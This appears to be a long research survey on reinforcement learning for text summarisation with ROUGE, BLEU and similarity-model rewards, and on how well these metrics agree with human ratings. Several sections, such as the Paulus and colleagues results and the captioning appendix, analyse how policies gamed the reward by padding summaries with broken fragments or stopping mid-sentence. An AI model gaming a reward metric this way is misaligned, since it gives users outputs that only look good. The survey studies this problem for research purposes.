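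Each choice now has its own reward, whereas REFRESH and BanditSum give a single reward to the whole extract. But the reward depends rigidly on order, because the formula compares each selected sentence with the highlight in the same position. In one of the paper's examples, a river rescue service had saved the Oxford University women's boat race crew from the Thames. The system's summary opens with the rescue, and its second sentence, about the crew training for the race, nearly repeats the first highlight. In training, the formula would have compared that sentence with the second highlight, about the recovery of the sunken boat, and given it almost no reward. The opening sentence would also have scored badly, since none of the highlights mentions the rescue.

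Chen and Bansal froze the abstractor because word-level reinforcement learning can raise ROUGE at the expense of fluent language. They did try training it on the reward as well, and overall ROUGE did not improve. Their experiments include something the REFRESH results lack, which is the same extractor before and after reinforcement learning:

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
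| Extractor, supervised | 40.17 | 18.11 | 36.41 | 22.81 |
| Extractor, after reinforcement learning | 41.47 | 18.72 | 37.76 | 22.35 |
| Extractor and abstractor, supervised | 38.38 | 16.12 | 36.04 | 19.39 |
| Extractor and abstractor, after reinforcement learning | 40.04 | 17.61 | 37.59 | 21.00 |

Training on ROUGE raised all three ROUGE scores in both versions, by 1.3 to 1.7 points on ROUGE-1. METEOR, an overlap score that also accepts synonyms and was not part of the reward, rose in the version where the abstractor rewrote the sentences but fell in the purely extractive version, so some of the extractive version's gain was specific to the metric used in training. With a final step that removes repeated phrases, the complete system scored 40.88 on ROUGE-1, 17.80 on ROUGE-2 and 38.54 on ROUGE-L, and was one of the first abstractive systems to beat lead-3 on all three.

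Rewriting also brings back errors that copying rules out. An article reported that a planned television film about the sitcom *Full House* would look at the bond between the cast members. One version of the system's summary read "the cast will look at the warm bond that grew between the cast". Almost every word matches the source, so the mistake barely lowers an overlap score.

Chen and Bansal had three crowd workers compare their complete system's summary of each of 100 test articles with that of See and colleagues' supervised model. On relevance, which included avoiding contradictions and repetition, the workers preferred the new system 137 times and the older one 120 times, with 43 ties. On readability, the count was 133 to 128, with 39 ties. The new system led by 1.35 points on ROUGE-1 and more than two on ROUGE-L, but random choices by the workers would have produced a gap at least as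 wide as the one on relevance about three times in ten.

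## Systems that write summaries word by word to maximise ROUGE

Chen and Bansal did not use the reward to train the network that writes the sentences, because earlier researchers had trained such networks to maximise ROUGE and the quality of the writing had dropped.

In such a system, every word is an action. The summariser that Paulus and colleagues built can pick any of 50,000 words at each step, or copy one from the article. It does this up to 100 times and then receives a single score. With so many possible summaries, training has to start from a supervised model. Ranzato and colleagues measure the benefit using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word. An untrained model with a 10,000-word vocabulary has a perplexity of about 10,000, while a good language model trained on one of their datasets has a perplexity of 50. Over ten words, that reduces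 the effective number of continuations from $10^{40}$ to about $10^{17}$. That is still too many to try, but the supervised model's samples are good enough for some to score visibly better than others.

### MIXER

Ranzato and colleagues found that switching gradually from imitation to reinforcement also helped. Their method, MIXER, begins with ordinary supervised training, then keeps the supervised loss for all but the last two or three words of each reference. The model writes those last words itself, and REINFORCE trains it on them using the score of the whole text. After a few passes through the data, the model writes the last four to six words, and so on until it writes everything. For a ten-word headline, the model is first given the eight opening words of the reference and writes the last two. Any difference in reward between two attempts must then come from those two words, which makes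 it easier to tell which words affected the score.

The summarisation task was to generate a news article's headline from its first sentence, with about 179,000 training examples. The reward was ROUGE-2 recall. Ranzato and colleagues also trained a version with BLEU as the reward. BLEU is the standard translation metric, which measures precision on sequences of one to four words and penalises outputs that are too short.

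| Training | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| MIXER, rewarded for ROUGE-2 | 16.2 | 5.8 |
| MIXER, rewarded for BLEU | 15.1 | 9.3 |

Training on ROUGE-2 raised ROUGE-2 by a quarter and lowered BLEU by more than a quarter. This is probably because lengthening a headline never lowers recall but does lower precision.

Nobody rated the headlines, but one published example shows that a headline can match more words and still get the meaning wrong. In the news story, Indonesian police were close to identifying body parts found after an explosion outside the Australian embassy. The supervised model wrote "indonesian police close to", followed by a placeholder for a rare word. MIXER's headline continued with "parts of australian embassy", which adds a matching word pair, "australian embassy", but wrongly describes the body parts as parts of the building.

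MIXER was also very sensitive to its settings, including the schedule for handing over words, according to *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016).

### Self-critical training

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, dropped both the schedule and the learned baseline. This is the method that Paulus and colleagues borrowed, in which the baseline is the reward of the model's own greedy output. Let $s_t(w)$ be the score the network gives word $w$ at step $t$, before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. One update with step size $\eta$ changes it by

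$$\Delta s_t(w) = \eta\,\big(r(y^s) - r(\hat{y})\big)\,\big(\mathbb{1}[w = y^s_t] - p_\theta(w)\big),$$

where $y^s$ is the sampled text, $\hat{y}$ is the greedy one, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the sample used that word and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the reference is again "police arrested the suspect on Monday" and the reward is ROUGE-L. The greedy output, "police arrested a man", scores 0.4. The model samples "police arrested the suspect", which scores 0.8, so the advantage is 0.4. At the third word, the model gave "a" a probability of 0.5, "the" 0.3 and "one" 0.2. With a step size of 1, the logit of "the" rises by $0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.28$, while the logits of "a" and "one" fall by 0.20 and 0.08. The probability of "the" rises from 30% to 40%, and that of "a" falls from 50% to 41%. Another update like this would make "the" the greedy choice, and later samples would be compared with a better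 baseline.

If the model instead samples "police detained a man", the summary is as accurate as the greedy output but scores only 0.2. Training therefore makes all four words less likely in their positions, including "police", which is in the reference.

On image captions, self-critical training raised CIDEr, a metric that compares a caption with several human ones, from 90.9 to 106.3, while MIXER reached 104.9. In a later comparison with a stronger network, plain REINFORCE averaged 110.4, REINFORCE with a learned baseline 113.2 and the self-critical version 113.8, so the advantage over a learned baseline was small. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) got better results by using the average reward of the other samples for the same image as the baseline, instead of the greedy output's reward. *LexLattice* (2026), an extractive summariser, uses the same kind of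 baseline with mean ROUGE as the reward.

Rennie and colleagues describe a problem in their appendix that also matters for summaries. At first, much of the gain in CIDEr came from sentence fragments such as "with a" and "and a", even though the version of the metric they used has safeguards against gaming. The fragments disappeared once the researchers counted the end-of-sentence marker as a word, which greatly reduced the reward for an unfinished sentence.

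### The highest ROUGE and the least readable summaries

Paulus and colleagues applied self-critical training to whole news summaries. They first trained a supervised model on CNN/DailyMail, feeding it the word it had just generated a quarter of the time to reduce exposure bias. They then trained one version further with the ROUGE-L reward alone and another with a mixture of that reward and the supervised loss. At test time, they barred all the models from repeating any three-word sequence.

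To check whether higher ROUGE scores meant better summaries, they randomly selected 100 test articles and had five crowd workers rate each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important parts of the article. The workers saw the article and its summaries side by side, including the published highlights, and did not know which was which.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
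|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Reward and supervised loss | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward-only model beat lead-3 by about two points of ROUGE-1 on this version of the data, which replaces names with codes. It had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L in the study, but human raters scored its summaries lowest on both of their measures, and readability dropped by more than two and a half points on a ten-point scale.

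The commonest fault was a trail of short, broken sentences towards the end. One article was about the racing driver Jenson Button, who missed the Bahrain Grand Prix because of a mechanical failure. The reward-only summary opens with two good sentences, then starts to break up ("Button has out-qualified."), and after "Lewis Hamilton has." it ends like this:

> In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. .

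This summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, against 41.6 for the supervised model's and 44.0 for the mixture's.

Some arithmetic shows why the fragments pay. If a summary of $S$ words has $M$ matches with a reference of $R$ words, then $F_1 = 2M/(S+R)$. Adding $n$ words that bring $m$ new matches raises the score whenever

$$\frac{m}{n} > \frac{F_1}{2}.$$

When a summary's ROUGE-1 score is 50, padding raises it if more than a quarter of the added words match the reference. The summary's last 14 words, from "Lewis Hamilton has" onwards, include five that match reference words not matched earlier: "Lewis", "Hamilton", "in", "races" (ROUGE ignores the plural) and "and". That is 36%, so the fragments raise ROUGE-1 by nearly three points.

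The training reward was ROUGE-L, which should be harder to maximise because the matching words must come in the same order. However, the standard ROUGE software compares a multi-sentence summary with the reference one sentence at a time and pools the matches, so a sentence consisting only of "And" can match an "and" anywhere in the reference. If the training reward worked the same way, a policy could avoid the order requirement by splitting its text into fragments. The scores fit this explanation, since ROUGE-L is 2.1 points below ROUGE-1 for the reward-only model, and 2.8 and 3.0 points below for the other two.

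When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence. The paper gives no reason, but the inequality above suggests one. With ROUGE-2 at about 16, padding raises the score if one added word pair in twelve matches, whereas with ROUGE-L at about 37 it takes nearly one word in five. Matching pairs are also rarer than matching words, so this can't be the whole explanation. If the reward was recall, as in MIXER, extra length never lowered the score. The abrupt endings are easier to explain. ROUGE gives no credit for finishing a sentence, and stopping early gives up any further matches, so the reward doesn't encourage the policy to stop before the limit. Rennie and colleagues fixed the same problem by counting the end marker as a word.

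### What the mixed loss does

The mixture that produced the most readable summaries is

$$L_{mixed} = \gamma L_{rl} + (1-\gamma) L_{ml}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984,$$

where $L_{rl}$ is the self-critical loss and $L_{ml}$ the supervised one. Google had used a similar combination for translation. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) gives the supervised objective a weight of 0.017 and the reward objective a weight of 1, in order to stabilise training. Paulus and colleagues wanted readable text. The supervised loss is in effect a language model, and they reasoned that a language model captures readability better than ROUGE does.

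The supervised loss matters more than its weight of 0.0016 suggests, partly because the two losses are on different scales. If a sampled summary beats the greedy one by five ROUGE points, or 0.05, the update weights each sampled word by about 0.05 and each reference word by 0.0016, around thirty times less. But the reward's effect changes direction from one sample to the next, and it disappears when the sampled and greedy summaries score the same. The supervised loss contributes to every update and always pushes towards the word an editor wrote. It also grows as the probability of that word falls. If the policy favours full stops so strongly that the probability of the correct next word drops from 0.5 to 0.001, the supervised loss on that word rises from 0.7 to 6.9.

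The mixture scored 1.3 points lower on ROUGE-1 than training on the reward alone, but almost three points higher on readability. It also scored higher than the supervised model, by 0.28 on readability and 0.31 on relevance. Paulus and colleagues report no margins of error, and I wouldn't put much weight on differences that small. On a second dataset, of *New York Times* articles, the mixture scored only 0.2 points lower on ROUGE-1 than the reward alone (47.03 against 47.22), but nobody rated those summaries.

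The mixed loss does not change the reward. A false sentence that shares words with the reference still scores well, and the language model only makes it read smoothly. The mixed-loss model's summary of the Bahrain article says that "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain." In the article, the team-mates are Lewis Hamilton and Nico Rosberg, and the 11 races are those since the two collided in Belgium. Despite these errors, the summary scored higher on ROUGE-1 than the supervised model's. The crowd workers rated readability and relevance, so the study has no separate measure of faithfulness.

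Jiang and Bansal (2018), in *Closed-Book Training to Improve Summarization Encoder Memory*, also used the ROUGE-L reward with a mixed loss, because Paulus and colleagues had found that the reward alone led to disfluent text. They started from a stronger supervised model and gained much less than Paulus and colleagues had. ROUGE-1 rose from 39.22 to 39.59 and ROUGE-2 from 17.02 to 17.18, while METEOR, which was not in the reward, rose by a full point. Systems trained on human comparisons later replaced the supervised term in the loss with a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the model it started from.

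### Whether the reward is responsible for the gains

Gains of a few tenths of a point may have little to do with the reward. Choshen, Fox and colleagues tested this on German–English translation in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019). Training with BLEU as the reward raised BLEU from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, BLEU rose to 30.72.

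Their explanation is that the training sharpens preferences the model already has, which they call the peakiness effect. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 80% and another 20%, and whichever word it samples earns a reward of 1. With a step size of 1 and no baseline, sampling the likelier word raises its probability to 86%, and sampling the other lowers it to 45%. The changes to the words' logits, the scores that determine these probabilities, cancel out on average because the reward is constant. But training rarely samples from the same context more than a few times, and four times out of five the update favours the word that was already likelier. Other researchers had found that making a text generator's distribution peakier can be enough to improve its measured performance.

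Choshen and colleagues also simulated how quickly REINFORCE can make a better word the top choice. They took real next-word distributions from a translation model and gave the correct word a reward of 2, the ten most likely words 1 and all others 0. The correct word became the top choice within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth, its probability had hardly changed after a million steps. In the actual translation system, when the top choice was wrong, the correct word was fourth or lower about half the time.

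Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied with experiments in two settings. When reinforcement learning used the same kind of text as the supervised stage, no method raised BLEU by more than about half a point, which left little room for a good reward to outperform a constant one. When the model had to adapt from one kind of text to another, the reward made a large difference. Plain policy gradient raised BLEU from 20.35 to 22.62, and using an average-reward baseline raised it to 24.53. A constant reward left BLEU at 20.35 even though it sharpened the distribution more than either of these methods, so sharpening cannot explain the gains. A baseline also makes poor samples less likely, which Kiegeland and Kreutzer found helped move correct words up from low ranks.

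Neither paper tested summarisation, though Choshen and colleagues expected their results to apply to other kinds of text generation. The constant-reward result cannot carry over directly to Paulus and colleagues' system, because in self-critical training a constant reward gives the sampled and greedy summaries the same score, so the advantage is zero and the reward term has no effect. The policy also learned from ROUGE to end its summaries with "In" and "And", since it is implausible that a supervised model rated 6.76 for readability already preferred those endings.

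The MIXER results are more mixed. The choice of reward clearly mattered, because two versions of the same model, trained by the same method, got very different BLEU scores when one was rewarded for ROUGE-2 and the other for BLEU. But the version trained on BLEU still improved on ROUGE-2 by about two thirds as much as the version trained on ROUGE-2. Some of that improvement must come from what the two metrics have in common. Some may come from sharpening, or from practice at continuing the model's own text, but these contributions can't be separated without a constant-reward run.

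The point about exploration applies better to summarisation. Training can only reinforce what a summariser sometimes writes, and CNN/DailyMail systems usually use the same articles for reinforcement learning as for supervised training, the setup in which Kiegeland and Kreutzer found the smallest gains. A graded reward such as ROUGE eases the problem. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained language models to produce a particular film quotation. With an all-or-nothing reward, a model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, but one that produced it about 0.5% of the time never did. With partial credit for getting close, training could teach even behaviour that the starting model almost never showed.

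Researchers have again raised the suspicion about uninformative rewards with large language models, mostly in mathematics. Clay and colleagues argue that random rewards can help when the training questions are narrow and the model already tends to answer them correctly, but do harm over a broad range of prompts. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of one model were trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, but their results differed. A gain from reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence about the reward unless the same model has also been trained with an uninformative reward for comparison.

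*Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026) compares two rewards for summarising conversations, using GRPO to train a model with three billion parameters. When the only reward was BERTScore, which uses a neural network to measure similarity, the summaries scored 47.2 on ROUGE-1. Adding ROUGE to the reward raised that to 58.0, while BERTScore went from 83.10 to 83.22.

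## How well overlap metrics agree with human judgement

ROUGE can rank summarisation systems in nearly the same order as people do but still be little better than chance at identifying which of two summaries of the same article people prefer. Researchers measure these two kinds of agreement separately, and agreement on individual summaries matters more for training.

### Ranking systems and ranking summaries

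Suppose people and a metric both score the summaries that several systems wrote for the same articles. A system-level correlation averages each system's scores over all the articles and then compares the two lists of averages. A summary-level correlation compares the scores within each article and averages the results. Write $m_{ij}$ for the metric's score of system $j$'s summary of article $i$, $h_{ij}$ for the human score, and a bar for an average over articles. With $N$ articles and $J$ systems,

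$$K_{\text{sys}} = K\big((\bar m_1, \dots, \bar m_J),\, (\bar h_1, \dots, \bar h_J)\big),$$

$$K_{\text{sum}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K\big((m_{i1}, \dots, m_{iJ}),\, (h_{i1}, \dots, h_{iJ})\big),$$

where $K$ is a correlation coefficient. The usual choice is Kendall's tau: the share of pairs that both lists put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.5 means that the metric gets 75% of pairs right, and a tau of 0 means 50%.

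In the invented scores below, each cell gives a human rating out of 7, then a ROUGE-1 score.

| | System A | System B | System C | Pairs ROUGE orders correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | 6 / 36 | 5 / 44 | 4 / 39 | 1 of 3 |
| Article 2 | 5 / 49 | 4 / 41 | 2 / 33 | 3 of 3 |
| Article 3 | 7 / 41 | 6 / 35 | 3 / 42 | 1 of 3 |
| Average | 6 / 42 | 5 / 40 | 3 / 38 | 3 of 3 |

Average ROUGE scores and average human ratings rank the systems in the same order, so the system-level tau is 1. Within articles, ROUGE orders only five of the nine pairs of summaries correctly, so the summary-level tau is 0.11. It ranks the best summary of article 1 last and the worst summary of article 3 first, but these errors cancel out in the averages.

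Reinforcement learning compares summaries within a row of this table, since self-critical training and GRPO both compare summaries of the same article. Adding a constant to every reward for one article leaves the expected update unchanged, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does. When ROUGE scores the worse of two summaries higher, the update favours that summary.

Training also averages over many articles, so purely random errors in the metric mostly cancel and only slow learning. Errors that correlate with something the policy can control, such as length or copying, do not cancel, and the policy learns to exploit them. A good system-level correlation offers little protection, because it covers only the systems in the study. During training, a policy can start to produce text unlike the output of those systems, such as the trailing fragments that Paulus and colleagues' raters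 found hard to read.

### The original case for ROUGE

Chin-Yew Lin's original paper, *ROUGE* (2004), included evaluations of the metric. The Document Understanding Conference (DUC), where research groups competed on shared summarisation tasks, used three of ROUGE's four measures. In a companion paper, Lin examined how well ROUGE worked on various DUC tasks. According to *SummEval*, Lin found that using several reference summaries brought ROUGE closer to human judgement, but that one was enough for the metric to be effective.

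DUC suited overlap metrics better than CNN/DailyMail does. Competitors wrote to a fixed length, and DUC 2004 supplied four human summaries for each set of articles. The systems were also weaker. *SummEval* cites later work by Maxime Peyrard showing that standard metrics agree with one another in the scoring range of those older summaries, but diverge widely in the higher range of current systems.

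Even so, according to a 2008 report, DUC competitors had tuned their systems until their ROUGE scores were indistinguishable from those of human summaries, although human evaluations of the systems had hardly improved. The report is cited in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018).

*The limits of automatic summarisation according to ROUGE* (Schluter, 2017) examined how high ROUGE scores can go. Human summaries in the DUC 2004 data averaged a ROUGE-1 of 39.9 when each was scored against the other three. A program with access to the references, which greedily picked source sentences to match them, reached 50.5. A score of 100 was impossible because ROUGE averages over the references, and no summary can match four different wordings at once. The program's best scores were 64.1 on Wikipedia articles and 83.6 on European court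 judgments, where the summaries were much longer, so the same ROUGE score can mean different things on different datasets.

Schluter assumed that ROUGE was accurate and collected no human ratings. The program could also see the references, unlike the human writers. But the ten-point gap means that people do not write the summaries that earn the highest reward. A policy whose ROUGE score kept rising would eventually outscore people, and ROUGE alone could not show whether the extra points reflected better summaries.

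### Measurements on neural summaries

Chaganty et al. asked crowd workers to rate CNN/DailyMail summaries from 1 to 3 on fluency, lack of redundancy and overall quality. The summaries came from two models by See et al., two by Paulus et al. and the published highlights. Workers who found a fault then had to edit the summary, and the amount of editing served as another measure of quality. For most systems, automatic metrics had a low to moderate correlation with the amount of editing.

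This is weaker evidence against ROUGE than it sounds, because the workers judged only the language and the study deliberately left out whether a summary contained the right information, which is what ROUGE is mainly supposed to measure. The paper's best-defined figure, a correlation of 0.31 between ROUGE-L and human judgement, comes from question answering. It was calculated across one system's answers to different questions, so it is neither a system-level nor a summary-level correlation. In that task, ROUGE-L seldom gave a wrong answer a high score, but about three quarters of the correct answers scored below 0.5.

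The study also put a price on imperfect agreement. Chaganty and colleagues combined a metric, computed for every output, with human ratings of a sample. This reduces the number of ratings needed by a factor of

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\rho^2+\gamma},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the metric and the average human rating, and $\gamma$ is the variance among raters of the same summary divided by the real variance between summaries. For overall quality, $\gamma$ was 1, so raters disagreed about a single summary as much as the summaries differed from one another. With that much noise, even a perfect metric would only halve the number of ratings. Across the summarisation and question-answering tests, the available metrics saved 7% to 13%.

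*SummEval* asked about content as well as language. Three people who had written research on summarisation rated 16 systems' summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles from 1 to 5. Consistency meant factual agreement with the article, and relevance meant selecting the important content. The researchers computed ROUGE against 11 references per article, the original highlights and ten more. These are the system-level taus:

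| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

ROUGE-L, which both Paulus et al. and Chen and Bansal used as a reward, has the lowest correlation in every column. On relevance, it orders about 62% of system pairs correctly. Copying may explain much of the higher figures for consistency. Most of these systems copied long passages from the article, which keeps a summary accurate, and the average length of those passages correlated with consistency (tau = 0.65).

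A system-level correlation can hide cases where a system scores higher on ROUGE-L but gets lower coherence ratings from experts. Chen and Bansal's system scored 38.1 on ROUGE-L, against 36.0 for See and colleagues' supervised model, but the experts rated its summaries much less coherent (2.38 against 3.29) and about equally relevant (3.52 against 3.55). Another system, which extended Paulus and colleagues' model with an extra reward for new wording, scored 37.3 and had the lowest coherence and consistency ratings in the study. The pattern is not limited to reinforcement learning, since Bottom-Up, a supervised system, scored 38.2 on ROUGE-L and only 2.73 on coherence.

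Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, made the human scores more reliable by asking a narrower question. They split each reference into short statements of single facts, and crowd workers marked which facts appeared in a system's summary. The summary's score was the proportion present. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the workers reached 0.76, compared with 0.49 for the crowd workers in *SummEval*. The test data covered 500 items from each of three datasets: CNN/DailyMail, XSum (news articles with one-sentence summaries) and SamSum (chat conversations). For ROUGE-1 recall, the taus were:

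| Dataset | System level | Summary level |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| XSum | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| SamSum | 0.93 | 0.44 |

These conditions are close to ideal for ROUGE, because the raters were careful and judged how much of the reference a summary contained, which ROUGE recall approximates. If we ignore ties, ROUGE-1 still ranks the wrong summary higher in roughly one pair in four on CNN/DailyMail and one in three on XSum. The alternatives did no better on CNN/DailyMail. BERTScore, a neural similarity measure, had a summary-level tau of 0.45, and a scoring method based on GPT-4 had 0.27.

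Agreement also depended on how different the systems were. Liu and colleagues sorted pairs of CNN/DailyMail systems into six groups by the difference in their human scores. In the group with the smallest differences, ROUGE-1's system-level tau was 0.09. A policy mostly has to learn from small differences, since its samples for one article all come from the same model. Böhm and colleagues had already replaced ROUGE in 2019 with a reward trained on 2,500 human judgements, and Stiennon and colleagues had found in 2020 that ROUGE did no better than chance on summaries from their stronger models.

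Human studies also often miss small differences. Liu and colleagues estimated that when two systems are one to two points apart on ROUGE-1 recall, a study of 100 articles has about a 20% chance of detecting a real difference between them, and a study of 500 has about a 50% chance. The comparison of BanditSum with REFRESH used 20 articles and Chen and Bansal's study used 100, so the near-ties in both are compatible with either a modest real improvement or none.

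### One reference, and often a poor one

Each CNN/DailyMail article comes with a single set of highlights, but a good summary may include different facts. For one article on the Nepal earthquake, the highlights gave the death toll, the rescue of a named survivor and an American helicopter flight. One system's summary described rescuers pulling a 15-year-old from the rubble of a building. In Chaganty and colleagues' study, a crowd worker made almost no corrections to this summary, but it scored only 0.27 for similarity to the highlights. That score came from a sentence-similarity model, so matching meanings instead of words doesn't remove the problem.

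More references would give credit to more of the valid choices, but badly written references do not help, and many of the highlights are badly written. The experts in *SummEval* rated the highlights below lead-3 on all four qualities, including relevance (3.77 against 4.14) and coherence (3.26 against 4.16). This agrees with the judgement of Stiennon and colleagues' labelers. One set of highlights, on the footballer Radamel Falcao, ended with "click here for the latest manchester united news", and a policy trained on ROUGE earns reward for matching those words.

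### Longer summaries score higher

Length distorts comparisons even when the references are good. DUC had fixed the length of summaries, but neural systems produce summaries of varying length, and researchers switched from ROUGE recall to $F_1$ because they believed it penalised excess length. Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, found that on CNN/DailyMail $F_1$ generally penalises extra length only above about 100 words. Nearly all the systems produce summaries shorter than that, and in that range $F_1$ rises steeply with length.

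Their clearest demonstration used a program that selects article sentences at random. Its ROUGE-1 score rose from 24.5 at 43 words to 29.6 at 85 words, even though it still chose sentences at random. This follows from the inequality in the previous section. At a score of 28, extra words raise $F_1$ if one in seven matches, and common words such as "the" and "in" supply many of those matches.

Sun and colleagues proposed dividing a system's score by the score of random sentences of the same total length. This reverses the field's most familiar comparison. Lead-3 scored 40.1 with summaries averaging 85 words, and See and colleagues' best model scored 39.2 with summaries averaging 62 words. After the division, lead-3 was 35% better than random selection and See and colleagues' model was 40% better. Neural summarisers therefore failed to beat lead-3 partly because their summaries were shorter.

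Readers also favour longer summaries. In a pilot study on 60 news articles, Sun and colleagues had crowd workers rate opening extracts of up to 50, 70, 90 or 110 words on a seven-point scale. The informativeness rating rose steadily with length, from 4.13 to 5.22, while the conciseness rating fell only from 4.58 to 4.32. Part of this preference is reasonable, because longer summaries contain more information. But a metric can agree with human raters simply because both reward length, and a policy can raise its score with either by writing more.

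### Different raters, different questions

Whether ROUGE agrees with people depends on what the people were asked. Liu and colleagues had the same pool of workers judge 12 systems' summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles in four ways, and the system-level tau with ROUGE-1 ranged from strongly positive to negative:

| What the workers judged | Tau with ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the reference | 0.84 |
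| Facts shared with the reference, adjusted for length | 0.64 |
| The summary alone, without the article | −0.06 |
| Coverage of the article's important information | −0.21 |

The last question, about coverage, is closest to what a reader wants from a summary, and on it ROUGE-1 tended to rank the systems in the opposite order to the workers. However, the workers may not have been judging coverage. Systems' average coverage ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with the ratings workers gave without seeing the article, and 0.88 with summary length. Among four workers examined more closely, coverage ratings correlated more with the same worker's ratings made without the article (0.40) than with other workers' coverage ratings (0.19). Much of the disagreement with ROUGE may therefore come from a general preference for longer or smoother text.

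In a comparison of four models, summaries by GPT-3, a large language model that had not been trained on the highlights used as references, contained the fewest facts from those references but got the highest rating for coverage of the article. The references themselves got the lowest rating. A system trained to maximise ROUGE would have learned to write less like GPT-3 and more like the references.

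Ratings also depend on who gives them. In *SummEval*, the correlation between expert and crowd ratings was close to zero. One summary was factually correct but clumsy and repetitive, with the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it full marks for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.2 for consistency and 2.8 for fluency. The experts' agreement with one another was initially 0.41, lower than the crowd's, and reached 0.71 only after a second round in which they could see each other's scores and discuss disputed cases.

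### Overlap as a reward when the references are good

Most of these problems come from the references, and language models can now write better ones cheaply. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested BLEU, the translation metric, with such references. They took about 900 pairs of chatbot answers in which a user had marked the better one, and had language models write reference answers to the same requests. With five references, BLEU agreed with the user's choice on 74% of the pairs. Two reward models trained on human preferences agreed on 76% to 78%, and always choosing the longer answer agreed on 65%.

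Agreement with human judgement depended heavily on the quality of the references. A single reference from a strong model gave over 72% agreement, while one from a very small model gave 61%, which is worse than judging by length alone. Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, so these figures measure the kind of agreement that reinforcement learning needs.

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward for GRPO on 5,000 requests, mostly writing tasks, and compared this with other ways of training on the same requests. The table shows average scores on four tests of instruction following.

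| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO, BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

The random-reward runs show that the gains on the Qwen models depend on what the reward measures. Most of the ROUGE experiments lacked this control. Training with BLEU as the reward came close to training with the reward model on two of the three language models, and human evaluators also found the two comparable. On Llama, supervised training on the references beat both.

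In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) got better results with a strong reward model than Chang and colleagues had with BLEU. They also trained their models to write out their reasoning before answering. On four tests of chat and creative writing, their version of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 24.0, against 11.6 for the version trained with BLEU. On Qwen2.5-7B, their lead was more than ten points. The reasoning explains only part of the difference, since a Llama model trained with the same reward model but without reasoning averaged 19.3 on the same tests.

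These finished models came from two research groups and were trained on different requests, so they differed in more than the reward. Chang and colleagues' own comparison isolates the reward better, and there the reward model led by at most 2.4 points. However, Bhaskar and colleagues show that training with a reward model can produce much better results than anyone has obtained with BLEU on these models.

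Neither study tested summarisation, but the finding about reference quality should carry over, because it concerns how overlap scores work, and the CNN/DailyMail highlights look more like the weak references than the strong ones. The experiments don't show whether ROUGE with several well-written references would make a good reward for summaries. That may be harder, because two summaries of one article can share almost all their words and differ in a single fact, while two chatbots' answers often differ in format, completeness and correctness at once.

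Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that people who build metrics and people who build reward models are solving the same problem without reading each other's work. Citations between the two fields make up less than 10% of the total. To show what the fields miss as a result, Gehrmann ran a small translation metric from 2022 on a test designed for reward models. The metric beat GPT-4o at choosing the better translation into German and Chinese, but did worse on translations into English.

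Gehrmann's other experiment used 7,793 summaries in several languages, which people had labelled according to whether the article supported everything in them. A metric trained on labels of this kind had a correlation of 0.59 with the human labels, compared with 0.50 for the best of the large language models that Gehrmann prompted as judges. The trained metric had the advantage of learning from the same dataset. Its success also doesn't support word-overlap metrics, because it is a neural network that takes the article as input and needs no reference summary.

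## Similarity models and other automatic scores as rewards

ROUGE does not count synonyms as matches or measure whether the sentences of a summary fit together. From about 2018, researchers tried to fix such faults without asking people to judge summaries. They built rewards from models trained for other purposes, such as predicting missing words, recognising the next sentence of an article or finding answers in Wikipedia.

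### Comparing words by their vectors

BERT is a language model trained to predict missing words. It represents each word of a text as a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. Words used in similar ways get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar their directions are, and it is 1 when the directions are the same.

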